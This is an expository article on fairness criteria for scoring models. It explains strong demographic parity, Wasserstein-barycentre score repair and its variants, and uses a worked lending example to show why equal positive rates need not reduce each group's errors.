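# Strong demographic parity as a fairness target: why equal positive rates need not reduce group losses

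## What do demographic parity, equal opportunity and group loss measure?

Strong demographic parity is a fairness criterion for machine-learning models that score people, such as the models banks use to rank loan applicants. A model satisfies it when its scores have the same distribution in every group, such as men and women or younger and older applicants. The same share of each group then passes wherever the bank sets its pass mark. Ordinary demographic parity is less strict because it requires equal pass rates only at the pass mark actually in use.

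Equal pass rates are easy to check and explain, and researchers have developed ways to adjust scores to produce them. But equal pass rates don't establish that the adjusted scores are more accurate for anyone.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

A classifier is a rule that predicts an unknown fact about a person from known ones. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a lender that uses credit history and income to predict whether an applicant will repay. Usually, a model first combines the applicant's details into a single score S. The lender then chooses a threshold t and accepts everyone who scores above it. The decision Ŷ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal.

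The label, written Y, is what the lender wants to predict. It is 1 if the records mark the applicant as qualified and 0 if they do not. Records can be wrong, and wrong more often about one group than another, which matters when deciding whether equal pass rates are the right aim. Until that question comes up, the labels count as correct.

Even when a lender needs only a yes or a no, a score is useful because it lets the lender choose the threshold and change it. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) point out in *Fair Regression* that people who make decisions about hiring, lending or admissions often resist tools that output only a yes or a no, because such tools limit their autonomy.

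A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its records mark 600 people in A and 300 in B as qualified. The lender's scores can be negative, so they are not probabilities. They are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.75 in A and from −0.85 to 0.15 in B, and the threshold is 0. Within each group, every qualified applicant scores higher than every unqualified one.

However, the scale means different things in the two groups. The 600 qualified people in A are those who score above 0.15, while the 300 in B are those who score above −0.15. A threshold of 0 is therefore too low for A and too high for B. The lender accepts 750 people from A, including 150 who are unqualified. It accepts 150 people from B and rejects another 150 who are qualified.

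### Rates and losses

Five quantities describe what has happened to each group. In the formulas, G is a person's group, g is A or B, and the bar inside the brackets means "among people for whom".

The base rate is the share of a group with a positive label, P(Y = 1 | G = g). Medical writers call it prevalence. Base rates differ between groups for many reasons, and breast cancer in women and men is an extreme example (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*).

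The positive rate is the share of a group that the lender accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g).

The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), is the share of a group's qualified people whom the lender accepts. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), is the share of the group's unqualified people whom the lender accepts.

Group loss is the average penalty for the decisions within one group, E[ℓ(Y, Ŷ) | G = g], where ℓ(Y, Ŷ) is the penalty chosen for deciding Ŷ when the label is Y. With the simplest penalty, 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, group loss is the group's error rate, P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = g). One can also compute the loss from the scores, for example as the squared difference between score and label.

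| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified (base rate) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Accepted (positive rate) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Accepted among the qualified (true positive rate) | 600 of 600 (100%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Accepted among the unqualified (false positive rate) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0 of 700 (0%) |
| Wrong decisions (group loss) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

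Losses need to be reported separately for each group because, as Zhao and Gordon (2019) note in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, total error can be small even when a minority's error is large. For example, if a lender is wrong about 1% of 9,900 people in the majority and about half of the 100 people in the minority, its overall error rate is only about 1.5%.

Two identities tie the table together:

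positive rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

error rate = base rate × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group A the positive rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75, and for B it is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15. Because the base rate appears in both identities, a group's positive rate can change even when the lender treats qualified and unqualified people exactly as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) notes that a tool with equal positive rates today can therefore lose that equality when the share of qualified people changes in one group, whereas equal true and false positive rates remain equal.

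### Which equality?

Most group fairness criteria pick one or two of these quantities and require them to be equal across groups.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender is far from parity, with a gap of 60 percentage points. US employment regulators use a looser, related test, the four-fifths rule, which says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. B's rate is 20% of A's. Passing such a test would show little, though. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, warns that the rule has no validity outside US employment law.

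The best-known objection to demographic parity is that it places no condition on which members of each group are accepted. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a decision maker can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Suppose the lender accepted the 450 best-scoring applicants from A and 450 applicants from B at random. Positive rates would be equal at 45%, but a qualified person would have a 75% chance of a loan in A and a 45% chance in B. The error rates would be 15% in A and about 48% in B. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen unintentionally when a model has had little training data from one group.

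Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In lending terms, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they come from. The criterion leaves the treatment of people who would default open. Equalized odds, which the same paper defines, covers them too, by requiring equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

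P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Accuracy parity requires equal error rates:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = A) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = B)

The lender fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but satisfies accuracy parity exactly. It makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but those in A are all false acceptances and those in B are all false refusals. Whether the two groups' losses are equal therefore depends on the penalty for each kind of error. If a bad loan costs the lender five times as much as a missed good one, the same decisions produce a loss of 0.75 per applicant in A and 0.15 in B. An applicant from B who would have repaid may well consider B's loss the greater one.

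A coin toss satisfies all of these criteria. If a lender accepts each applicant with probability one half, the positive rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and error rate all average 50% in both groups. The lender's actual tool fails three of the four criteria, yet it makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as the coin toss in each group. Equal rates between groups do not show how high or low those rates are, so judging a tool's quality requires looking at the group losses themselves.

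### Strong demographic parity

Demographic parity concerns decisions, so whether a model satisfies it can depend on the decision threshold. For example, suppose four applicants from the north of a city score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and four from the south score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, two applicants from each group pass, so parity holds. At 0.75, two northerners and no southerners pass, which favours the north. At 0.25, two northerners and all four southerners pass, which favours the south.

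Thresholds change in practice. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) mentions college admissions, where the threshold has to be adjusted because the numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proposed strong demographic parity to deal with this. They require the score itself, rather than the decision, to be statistically independent of the group:

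P(S > t | G = A) = P(S > t | G = B), for every threshold t

If the two sides agree for every t, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and any common threshold gives equal positive rates. A lender that sets a different threshold for each group can still produce unequal rates.

Jiang and colleagues also measure how far a model falls short of strong demographic parity. Their measure is the gap in positive rates between two groups, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions, which is the smallest average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. When the groups are the same size, this distance can be calculated by ranking the scores in each group, pairing people by rank, and averaging the differences within pairs. In the city example every pair is 0.2 apart, so the average gap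 is 20 percentage points, even though the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is zero.

Jiang and colleagues found the same thing on real data. One of their datasets covers 41,188 bank customers, and the task is to predict who will subscribe to a term deposit. They divided the customers into five age groups and tried a correction that adds a constant to each group's scores, chosen for a threshold of 0.5. The gap at 0.5, summed over the five groups, fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the gap averaged over a hundred thresholds rose from 0.134 to 0.367. Across the paper's four datasets, the correction widened the average gap on two and narrowed it on the other two. It narrowed the gap at 0.5 on all four, so checking only that threshold would not have revealed the wider average gaps.

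Equal average scores do not guarantee equal positive rates at every threshold either. Developers often compare averages because, as *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) explains, the number of people above a threshold changes in jumps as they adjust a model, which makes it awkward to optimise, while the average score changes smoothly. The northerners and southerners both average 0.5, but their positive rates differ at a threshold of 0.75. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on US survey data about employment, with a penalty on the difference in average scores between men and women. The averages came out almost the same, but the distributions still differed.

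Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, call equality of average predictions weak demographic parity, to distinguish it from strong demographic parity. In their motor insurance data, the average predicted chance of a claim is 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. Raising every woman's prediction by 5.8% and lowering every man's by 3% equalises the averages. They consider this too simplistic because it ignores the other differences between the two distributions.

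The lender's scores for groups A and B fail strong demographic parity because each applicant in A scores 0.60 higher than the applicant at the same rank in B. The gap in positive rates is 60 points for any threshold between −0.25 and 0.15, and it disappears only when the threshold is so low that everyone passes or so high that no one does.

### Decisions and labels

The formulas for equal opportunity, equalized odds, accuracy parity and group loss all include the label Y, but the formulas for weak and strong demographic parity do not. Fairlearn describes demographic parity as a comparison of predictions between groups in which "true values are ignored".

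Randomly shuffling the scores among the thousand people in group B leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The lender still accepts 150 people from B, and every measure of demographic parity stays the same at every threshold. But only about 45 of the 150 are now qualified, the lender refuses about 255 qualified people, and the error rate in B rises from 15% to about 36%. The error rate changes because group loss depends on which people hold each score, whereas strong demographic parity constrains only how many do.

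Low group losses also need not produce equal positive rates. A lender whose decisions all matched the labels would have zero loss in both groups but positive rates of 60% and 30%, so it would miss demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

Distributional repair changes the scores of A and B until their distributions coincide, which closes the gap between their positive rates of 75% and 15%. Each group had 150 wrong decisions before the repair. Whether it has fewer afterwards depends on which applicants cross the threshold as the scores move, and parity does not constrain that.

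## How does distributional repair produce equal positive rates?

Distributional repair assigns scores by rank within each group. If applicants who hold the same rank in their groups receive the same score, from the first rank to the last, the groups satisfy strong demographic parity. The remaining step is to choose the score for each rank.

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman and colleagues proposed averaging the groups' values at each rank. They did this to a model's input features, such as income, one at a time. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues connected the method to optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. They extended the method to several features at once and bounded the loss of accuracy it can cause.

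### Rank, average, reassign

Two functions describe a group's scores. The distribution function F_g(x) is the share of group g that scores x or less, so it turns a score into a rank between 0 and 1. The quantile function Q_g(u) goes the other way and returns the score at rank u. Repairing the score x of a person in group g takes three steps:

1. Find the person's rank within the group, u = F_g(x).
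2. Look up the score at rank u in each group and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the population: Q̄(u) = p_A Q_A(u) + p_B Q_B(u).
3. Give the person that average as the new score.

In one line, the repaired score is T_g(x) = Q̄(F_g(x)).

The lender in the previous section has scores that run evenly from −0.25 to 0.75 in group A and from −0.85 to 0.15 in group B. An applicant in A who scores 0.05 outranks 30% of A, and the applicant at the same rank in B scores −0.55. Repair gives both the average, −0.25. Averaging at every rank lowers each score in A by 0.3 and raises each score in B by 0.3, without using the labels. Both groups now run from −0.55 to 0.45, and the lender's threshold of 0 accepts 45% of each. Three hundred people in A lose a loan they would have had, and 300 in B gain one.

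The shift need not be the same for everyone. In the earlier city example, four northerners score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and four southerners score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Averaging by rank gives both groups 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Low-scoring northerners move up while high-scoring ones move down. In both examples people keep their order within their group, because the average never falls as rank rises.

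Group sizes also affect the repair, and the smaller group's scores move more. If A made up 90% of the lender's applicants, A's scores would fall by 0.06, B's would rise by 0.54, and the lender would accept 69% of each group.

The averaged distribution is called the Wasserstein barycentre. It minimises the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein-2 distances from the groups. For one-dimensional scores, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two groups is the average squared difference between the scores of people at the same rank. A and B are 0.6 apart at every rank. Moving each group by 0.3 gives an average squared distance of 0.09, whereas leaving A alone and moving B by 0.6 gives 0.18.

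Jiang and colleagues used plain distance instead, and showed that the corresponding repair changes scores as little as possible on average. But more than one repair can achieve this minimum. With two groups of equal size, moving both groups' scores 0.3 toward each other changes scores by the same average amount as moving only B's by 0.6.

Groups in real samples rarely have the same number of people, which complicates the repair. Suppose two applicants in one group score 0.4 and 0.8, three in another score 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and the groups carry equal weight. The applicant with 0.4 makes up the bottom half of the first group, which corresponds to the lowest person in the second group and half of the middle one. If each person receives a single score, averaged over their counterparts, the first group ends up with about 0.23 and 0.63 and the second with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 then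 accepts half of the first group and a third of the second. Del Barrio and colleagues avoid this by splitting each person's record into weighted copies, one for each counterpart, so that the two groups' repaired scores match exactly.

### Repairing features or repairing scores

A lender can apply this method to the data before training a model, or to the scores afterwards, and the two guarantees differ.

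If repair gives the features the same joint distribution in every group, anything a model computes from them also has the same distribution in every group. Every classifier that uses only the repaired features therefore has equal positive rates, including any built later. Del Barrio and colleagues had in mind companies that cannot change their models or would find changing them intrusive, and data holders who have no access to the labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the model also receives an unrepaired feature or group membership.

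Repairing one feature at a time does not ensure that the features, taken together, have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose half of each group has a steady job and half has savings. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing them separately changes nothing. But in group A the people with steady jobs are also the ones with savings, while in group B everyone has exactly one of the two. A rule that requires both accepts half of A and nobody from B. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore move whole records. With several features, people no longer have a single rank, so the method pairs records across the groups in the way that minimises the average squared distance and moves each record towards its partner.

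Repairing scores is simpler, since there is only one number per person. It guarantees only that positive rates are equal at every threshold on that score. If a loan officer adds points for home ownership after the repair, the positive rates can differ again. In both versions, whoever runs the repair has to know each applicant's group, because the repair uses the applicant's rank within that group.

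### The most accurate predictor that satisfies parity

Many score adjustments would equalise the distributions. For example, a lender could give everyone a random score. The argument for averaging quantiles is based on a result about accuracy, which Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* for numerical predictions, such as a salary.

They start from the best unconstrained prediction, f(x, g) = E[Y | X = x, G = g], which is the expected label for someone with features x in group g. Among all predictors that satisfy strong demographic parity, they look for the one with the smallest mean squared error. Provided the predictions in each group have a density, so that no single value occurs with positive probability, the answer is

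fair prediction = Σ_k p_k Q_k(F_g(f(x, g))),

where k runs over the groups and Q_k and F_g describe the distributions of f. This is the repair formula again, applied to f. The squared error that parity adds equals the weighted average squared distance from the groups' distributions to their barycentre.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate it with pay. Suppose that 40% of candidates belong to a minority, and that the market would pay the median minority candidate £30,000 and the median majority candidate £40,000. The formula assigns both 0.4 × 30,000 + 0.6 × 40,000 = £36,000. Together they cost the employer £72,000 instead of £70,000, because the average gives more weight to the larger group, which is better paid.

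Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet also derived the optimal fair predictor in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020), framing it as the parity-satisfying predictor closest to a given one.

The result depends only partly on squared error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* that for a broad class of losses, the best fair predictor still works through ranks, and only the value assigned to each rank changes. That value is the number that minimises the expected loss at that rank, averaged over the groups. It is the weighted average of the quantiles for both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that predict probabilities. For absolute error it is the median of a mixture of distributions, which in general has no formula.

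Chzhen and colleagues also give a procedure for real data that needs labels to estimate f but not to repair it. The developer takes a second, unlabelled sample from each group and splits it in half, using one half to estimate ranks and the other to estimate quantiles. Adding a tiny random number to each prediction breaks ties. However bad the original model is, the largest gap in positive rates between two groups, over all thresholds, averages at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the size of the smaller group's unlabelled sample. With 10,000 people in that sample, this bound is about 6 percentage points, though actual gaps may be much smaller.

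*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) gives conditions under which repairing a finished model can do as well as building parity into training. If estimating the repair is no harder than the underlying prediction problem, repairing a good ordinary model achieves the best worst-case rate of error available to any method that satisfies parity in the limit. Error here means distance from the best fair predictor, not from the labels, so the theorem does not limit how much accuracy is lost by imposing parity.

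These results all concern mean error over the whole population, and they compare a repaired model only with other models that satisfy parity. The optimality theorem also assumes that the repair starts from the expected label. The lender's scores do not meet that assumption, because the same score means different things in A and B. Averaging such scores equalises the positive rates, but the theorem does not show that this is the most accurate way to do so.

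### When ordinary and strong parity coincide

*Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) showed that requiring strong parity instead of ordinary demographic parity does not make the best yes-or-no classifier less accurate, even though strong parity looks much more demanding. The most accurate classifier that satisfies ordinary demographic parity is the optimal fair score from the previous formula, thresholded at one half.

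Here f is a person's probability of a positive label. Within each group, the most accurate way to accept a given share of people is to accept those with the highest f. Parity requires the same share in each group, so the only remaining choice is how far down the ranks to go. Accepting the people at the next rank in every group reduces errors if their average f, weighted by group size, is above one half, and increases errors if it is below. That weighted average is Q̄(u), the repaired score at rank u, so stopping where the repaired score crosses one half gives the fewest errors.

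In an example that Gaucher and colleagues plot, the unconstrained classifier accepts 70% of one group and 24% of the other, and the best classifier under parity accepts 47% of each. The parity classifier applies a single threshold of 0.5 to repaired scores, which is equivalent to applying separate thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 to the original scores. Similarly, when the lender accepts people with repaired scores above 0, it accepts the same people as it would by using the original scores with thresholds of 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B.

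The theorem requires each group's probabilities to have a continuous distribution over an interval, and the equivalence holds only at the optimum. Away from the optimum the two can differ, as they did with the constant corrections that Jiang and colleagues tested. Gaucher and colleagues extend the result to other performance measures, including the F1-score, which combines the share of accepted people who are qualified with the share of qualified people who are accepted. For these measures, the repaired score stays the same and only the cut-off changes. They say they are explaining the constraint, not arguing for or against it as a policy.

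### How much accuracy can total repair cost?

Total repair moves every group all the way to the common distribution. Del Barrio and colleagues limit its cost in their Theorem 4.3. They compare the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with the original features and the group, R(X, G), with the lowest it can reach with the repaired features alone, R(X̃). The theorem states that

R(X̃) − R(X, G) ≤ 2√2 · K · √(Σ_g p_g W₂²(μ_g, μ̃_g)),

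where μ_g and μ̃_g are the distributions of group g's features before and after repair, and W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance. The sum under the root measures how far the repair moves people.

The constant K comes from the condition that, within each group, the probability of a positive label is a Lipschitz function of the features, so moving a distance d in the features changes the probability by at most K × d. Without this condition, a small move could change the probability sharply, and the distance moved would not limit the loss of accuracy.

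The barycentre makes the sum in the bound as small as possible, which is a reason to choose it as the target. But minimising an upper bound need not minimise the increase in error itself, and del Barrio and colleagues present the choice as a guideline. Gaucher and colleagues later removed the Lipschitz condition for classifiers that use the best available probabilities. In their version, the increase in error is at most the square root of the weighted average squared distance from the groups' probabilities to their barycentre.

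An invented example shows how loose the bounds can be. Two groups are equal in size. Repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9 in the first group and from 0.1 to 0.7 in the second. Repair lowers the first group's probabilities by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.1, so both run from 0.2 to 0.8. The best unconstrained classifier misclassifies 33.3% of people and the best classifier under parity misclassifies 35%, so parity adds 1.7 percentage points of error. Gaucher and colleagues' bound on this increase is 10 points, and del Barrio and colleagues' bound, with K = 1, is 28.

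Neither bound applies to the lender. Its labels jump from unqualified to qualified at a score of 0.15 in A and −0.15 in B, so no value of K is large enough. The probability of a positive label is also always 0 or 1, which violates the continuity that Gaucher and colleagues assume. Even where the bounds hold, they cover the combined error rate of both groups, so they don't show how the errors are split between the groups.

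### Partial repair

When total repair reduces accuracy too much, a developer can use partial repair instead. Del Barrio and colleagues compare two methods, each controlled by a number λ from 0 (no repair) to 1 (total repair).

Geometric repair, attributed to Feldman and colleagues, moves each person's value x the same fraction λ of the way to its repaired value T_g(x), giving λT_g(x) + (1 − λ)x. With λ = 0.5, the lender's scores fall by 0.15 in A and rise by 0.15 in B. The lender then accepts 60% of A and 30% of B, which halves the gap in positive rates from 60 points to 30.

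Partial repair does not guarantee that proportional improvement. Suppose A's values run evenly from 2 to 3 and B's from −3 to −2, with equal numbers in each group. The barycentre runs from −0.5 to 0.5. After 80% repair, A's values run from 0 to 1 and B's from −1 to 0. The ranges still do not overlap, so anyone can tell a person's group from their value, and a threshold of 0 accepts everyone in A and nobody in B. The ranges begin to overlap only beyond 80% repair, and at 90% the same threshold still accepts 75% of A and 25% of B.

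Del Barrio and colleagues generalize the example. If one group's values run from K to K + 1 and the other's from −K − 1 to −K, the groups remain perfectly identifiable until λ exceeds 2K/(2K + 1). (This K is a position on the scale, not the Lipschitz constant.) With K = 2 the limit is 80%, and with K = 50 it is 99%.

Geometric repair shrinks the distance between the groups' distributions, but how easily someone can identify a person's group depends on how much those distributions overlap. Total variation distance measures this overlap, ranging from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It equals the largest gap in positive rates that any yes-or-no rule based on the data could produce. Del Barrio and colleagues show that the lowest possible error rate in guessing a person's group, averaged over the two groups, is half of one minus the total variation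 distance.

Their alternative is random repair. Each person independently receives the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original. The repaired share of each group has the same distribution, so the total variation distance between the groups cannot exceed 1 − λ. With K = 2 and 80% repair, a threshold of 0 accepts 60% of A and 40% of B, compared with 100% and 0% under geometric repair. A fixed classifier's error rate is also easy to predict, because it is a weighted average of its error rates on the original and fully repaired data.

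Random repair helps most when the groups start far apart. The lender's groups already overlap, and at λ = 0.5 both methods leave a total variation distance of 0.3 and positive rates of 60% and 30%. Random repair can also give different decisions to two applicants in A who both score 0.2. If the coin flip leaves one at 0.2 and moves the other to −0.1, only the first gets the loan. An applicant who keeps a score of 0.1 would also get a loan, while the second applicant, who started with a higher score, would not. Geometric repair never reorders people within a group.

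### Approximate parity

Several papers from 2026 replace λ with an explicit limit on inequality. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) caps the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' prediction distributions at ε and finds the most accurate predictor within that cap. Setting ε to 0 restores strong parity.

With two groups and squared error, the solution keeps the weighted average at each rank and changes only the gap between the groups. How the gap changes depends on which Wasserstein distance is capped. Suppose one group's predicted salaries exceed the other's by £0, £2,000, £4,000 and £10,000 at four equally spaced ranks. The table shows the gaps that remain when each distance is capped at half its original value.

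| Cap on | Rule | Remaining gaps (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (Wasserstein-1) | Subtract the same amount from every gap, stopping at zero | 0; 0; 1,000; 7,000 |
| Root-mean-square gap (Wasserstein-2) | Multiply every gap by the same fraction | 0; 1,000; 2,000; 5,000 |
| Largest gap (Wasserstein-∞) | Cut off every gap at the tolerance | 0; 2,000; 4,000; 5,000 |

The Wasserstein-2 rule is the same as geometric repair with λ chosen to meet the tolerance. The choice of distance therefore affects who benefits. A cap on the average gap closes small differences completely but leaves most of the large difference at the top, while a cap on the largest gap does the reverse.

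Under the Wasserstein-2 rule, the added squared error grows with the square of the fraction repaired. A halfway repair therefore adds a quarter as much squared error as a full repair, and the last steps toward parity add the most. Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a simulation, where the halfway setting removed almost half of the gap and added about a quarter as much error as full repair.

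They then predicted the logarithm of income for workers in California, using 207,019 records from a 2018 US census survey. Adjusting the predictions for White and non-White workers to exact parity cut the distance between them by more than 90% on new data. The model's R², the share of variation in outcomes it explains, fell from 0.582 to 0.574. Allowing about half the original gap to remain recovered roughly 61% of that loss. The drop here was small, but in a separate simulated classification task exact parity reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 70.2%. The size of the drop depends on how far apart the groups' predictions are before the adjustment, and neither result measures accuracy within a single group.

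The California data also show why Wang and colleagues cap the gap between every pair of groups. Among White, Black and Asian workers, the largest gap on new data was between Black and Asian workers at every tolerance. A method that compared each group only with White workers, who made up about three quarters of the sample, would have missed it.

### Parity at chosen thresholds or in the tail

Repair can also change predictions less if it enforces parity only where decisions happen. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, require the same share of each group to fall below each of a few chosen values and leave the rest of the distribution free. They point out that pay-transparency rules in the EU and UK call for medians and quartiles, and that lending audits often compare approval rates at the cut-offs in use.

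For the lender, the requirement might be that 45% of each group scores above 0. The smallest change in scores that meets it moves only the people nearest the threshold. Those in A who score between 0 and 0.3 drop to 0, those in B who score between −0.3 and 0 rise to just above 0, and everyone else keeps their score. The decisions are the same as under total repair, but the average squared change in scores is 0.009 instead of 0.09. Charpentier and colleagues find the optimal predictor by adding a penalty for scoring below each chosen value. They set the penalties separately for each group and adjust them until the shares meet the requirement.

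*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) describes a method that enforces parity only above a threshold, at every level. The paper's examples are a hospital that gives its highest-risk patients intensive monitoring and an agency that ranks applicants for subsidised housing. In such cases, differences among people far from selection may not matter. The developer sets the threshold and the share p of each group that should fall below it. People ranked above p receive the averaged quantile, as in total repair, but never less than the threshold. People ranked below p keep their own predictions, capped at the threshold.

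The methods give the lender these positive rates, with A first and B second. The threshold-only and tail versions are both designed to give 45% acceptance at 0.

| Method | Threshold −0.3 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% and 45% | 75% and 15% | 45% and 0% |
| Total repair | 75% and 75% | 45% and 45% | 15% and 15% |
| Geometric repair, λ = 0.5 | 90% and 60% | 60% and 30% | 30% and 0% |
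| Parity at 0 only | 100% and 45% | 45% and 45% | 45% and 0% |
| Parity above 0 only | 100% and 45% | 45% and 45% | 15% and 15% |

A lender that enforces parity only at 0 and later raises its threshold to 0.3 again accepts 45% of A and nobody from B. The tail version keeps the rates equal at 0.3, but not if the lender lowers the threshold to −0.3. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, or let an organisation claim compliance without addressing the harm. They recommend that developers publish the points they chose, test how other choices change the results, and report differences in error between groups alongside the positive rates.

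## Why can group losses stay as large after repair?

Under total repair, the lender closes its 60-point gap in positive rates by accepting the 450 best-scoring people from each group. But with 600 qualified people in A and 300 in B, it makes as many mistakes as before.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 750 | 450 | 150 | 450 |
| Qualified people refused | 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
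| Unqualified people accepted | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Error rate | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The repair changes only the kind of mistake the lender makes in each group. The 150 qualified people in B who used to be refused now get loans, while 150 qualified people in A are now refused. If a bad loan costs the lender five times as much as a missed good one, A's loss falls from 0.75 to 0.15 per applicant and B's rises from 0.15 to 0.75.

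All of these mistakes were avoidable, since accepting the top 60% of A and the top 30% of B would produce no errors. With a perfect ranking, a group's error rate is the distance between its positive rate and its base rate. Repair moved A's positive rate from 15 points above its base rate to 15 points below, and B's from 15 points below to 15 points above, so each group's error rate stayed at 15%.

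Losses can stay high after repair because repair does not use the labels, because it cannot improve the ranking within a group, or because parity forces errors. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### Repair takes no account of the labels

The repair formula does not use the labels, so the same scores always get the same repair. If the lender's scores stay fixed and only the number of qualified people changes, with the qualified people still at the top of each group's ranking, the repair does not change.

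| Base rates in A and B | Error rate in each group before repair | Error rate in each group after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 15% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% and 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 45% and 45% | 30% | 0% |

In the first row, the original threshold was exactly right, and repair introduces 300 wrong decisions in each group. In the last row, the original scores were too high for A and too low for B by the amount that repair removes. Repair always moves the groups' positive rates toward each other, but losses fall only if each group's rate also moves toward its own base rate.

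The lender happens to do best with geometric repair at λ = 0.5, which accepts 60% of A and 30% of B and makes no errors. Random repair at λ = 0.5 gives the same positive rates but has an error rate of 15% in both groups, because it randomly accepts some unqualified people and rejects equally many qualified ones. Neither procedure identifies 0.5 as the right setting. A developer would need labels to find it, and could use those labels to set the two groups' thresholds directly.

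A trained model can have a narrower parity gap without making better decisions for everyone. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), a tighter limit on the gap between men and women narrowed it by shifting the two groups' positive rates and true positive rates by unequal amounts, not by improving decisions uniformly for both groups.

### Repair keeps each group's ranking

Repair keeps people in the same order within their group, so any cut-off on the repaired scores selects the same people from that group as some cut-off on the original scores. Every pair of true and false positive rates that the lender can reach in a group after repair was therefore available before. These pairs form the group's ROC curve, and repair moves the group to another point on that curve without changing the curve.

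That does no harm in A or B, where the curve includes a point with no errors, but it can do harm when the ranking is poor. Suppose B's scores carried no information, as in the earlier shuffling example, where accepting 150 people from B gave an error rate of about 36%. After repair the lender accepts 450 people, of whom about 135 are qualified and 315 are not, and it refuses 165 qualified people. The error rate rises to 48% because only 30% of B is qualified, so each extra person accepted at random is more likely to be unqualified than qualified.

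A's error rate is still 15%, so repair has closed the gap in positive rates but widened the gap in error rates from 21 points to 33. Some people in B gain, because the lender now refuses 165 of the group's 300 qualified people, down from 255. But the lowest error rate possible for B with these scores is 30%, which the lender would reach by refusing everyone in B, including the qualified people. Reducing B's errors without shutting out its qualified people therefore requires more accurate scores for B.

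What would improve them depends on why they are poor. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected loss in each group into three parts:

group loss = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the loss that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available variables. Bias is the loss between that best prediction and the model's typical prediction across possible training samples. Variance is the loss caused by the model's predictions changing from one training sample to another. The formula holds as written for squared error. For yes-or-no errors, noise and variance have weights that can be negative, because a prediction that differs from the best one is sometimes right by luck.

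If the lender's training data contain few applicants from B, variance may be the main problem, and collecting more records from B should help. To estimate how much, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size and fit each group's loss with a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the loss that more records of the same kind would not remove. If the model is too rigid to fit both groups, as a straight line can be when the true pattern is curved, the lender needs a more flexible model. If the variables predict repayment poorly in B, the lender needs to measure something else. Chen and colleagues suggest finding clusters of people in which the groups' losses differ most and collecting new variables for them.

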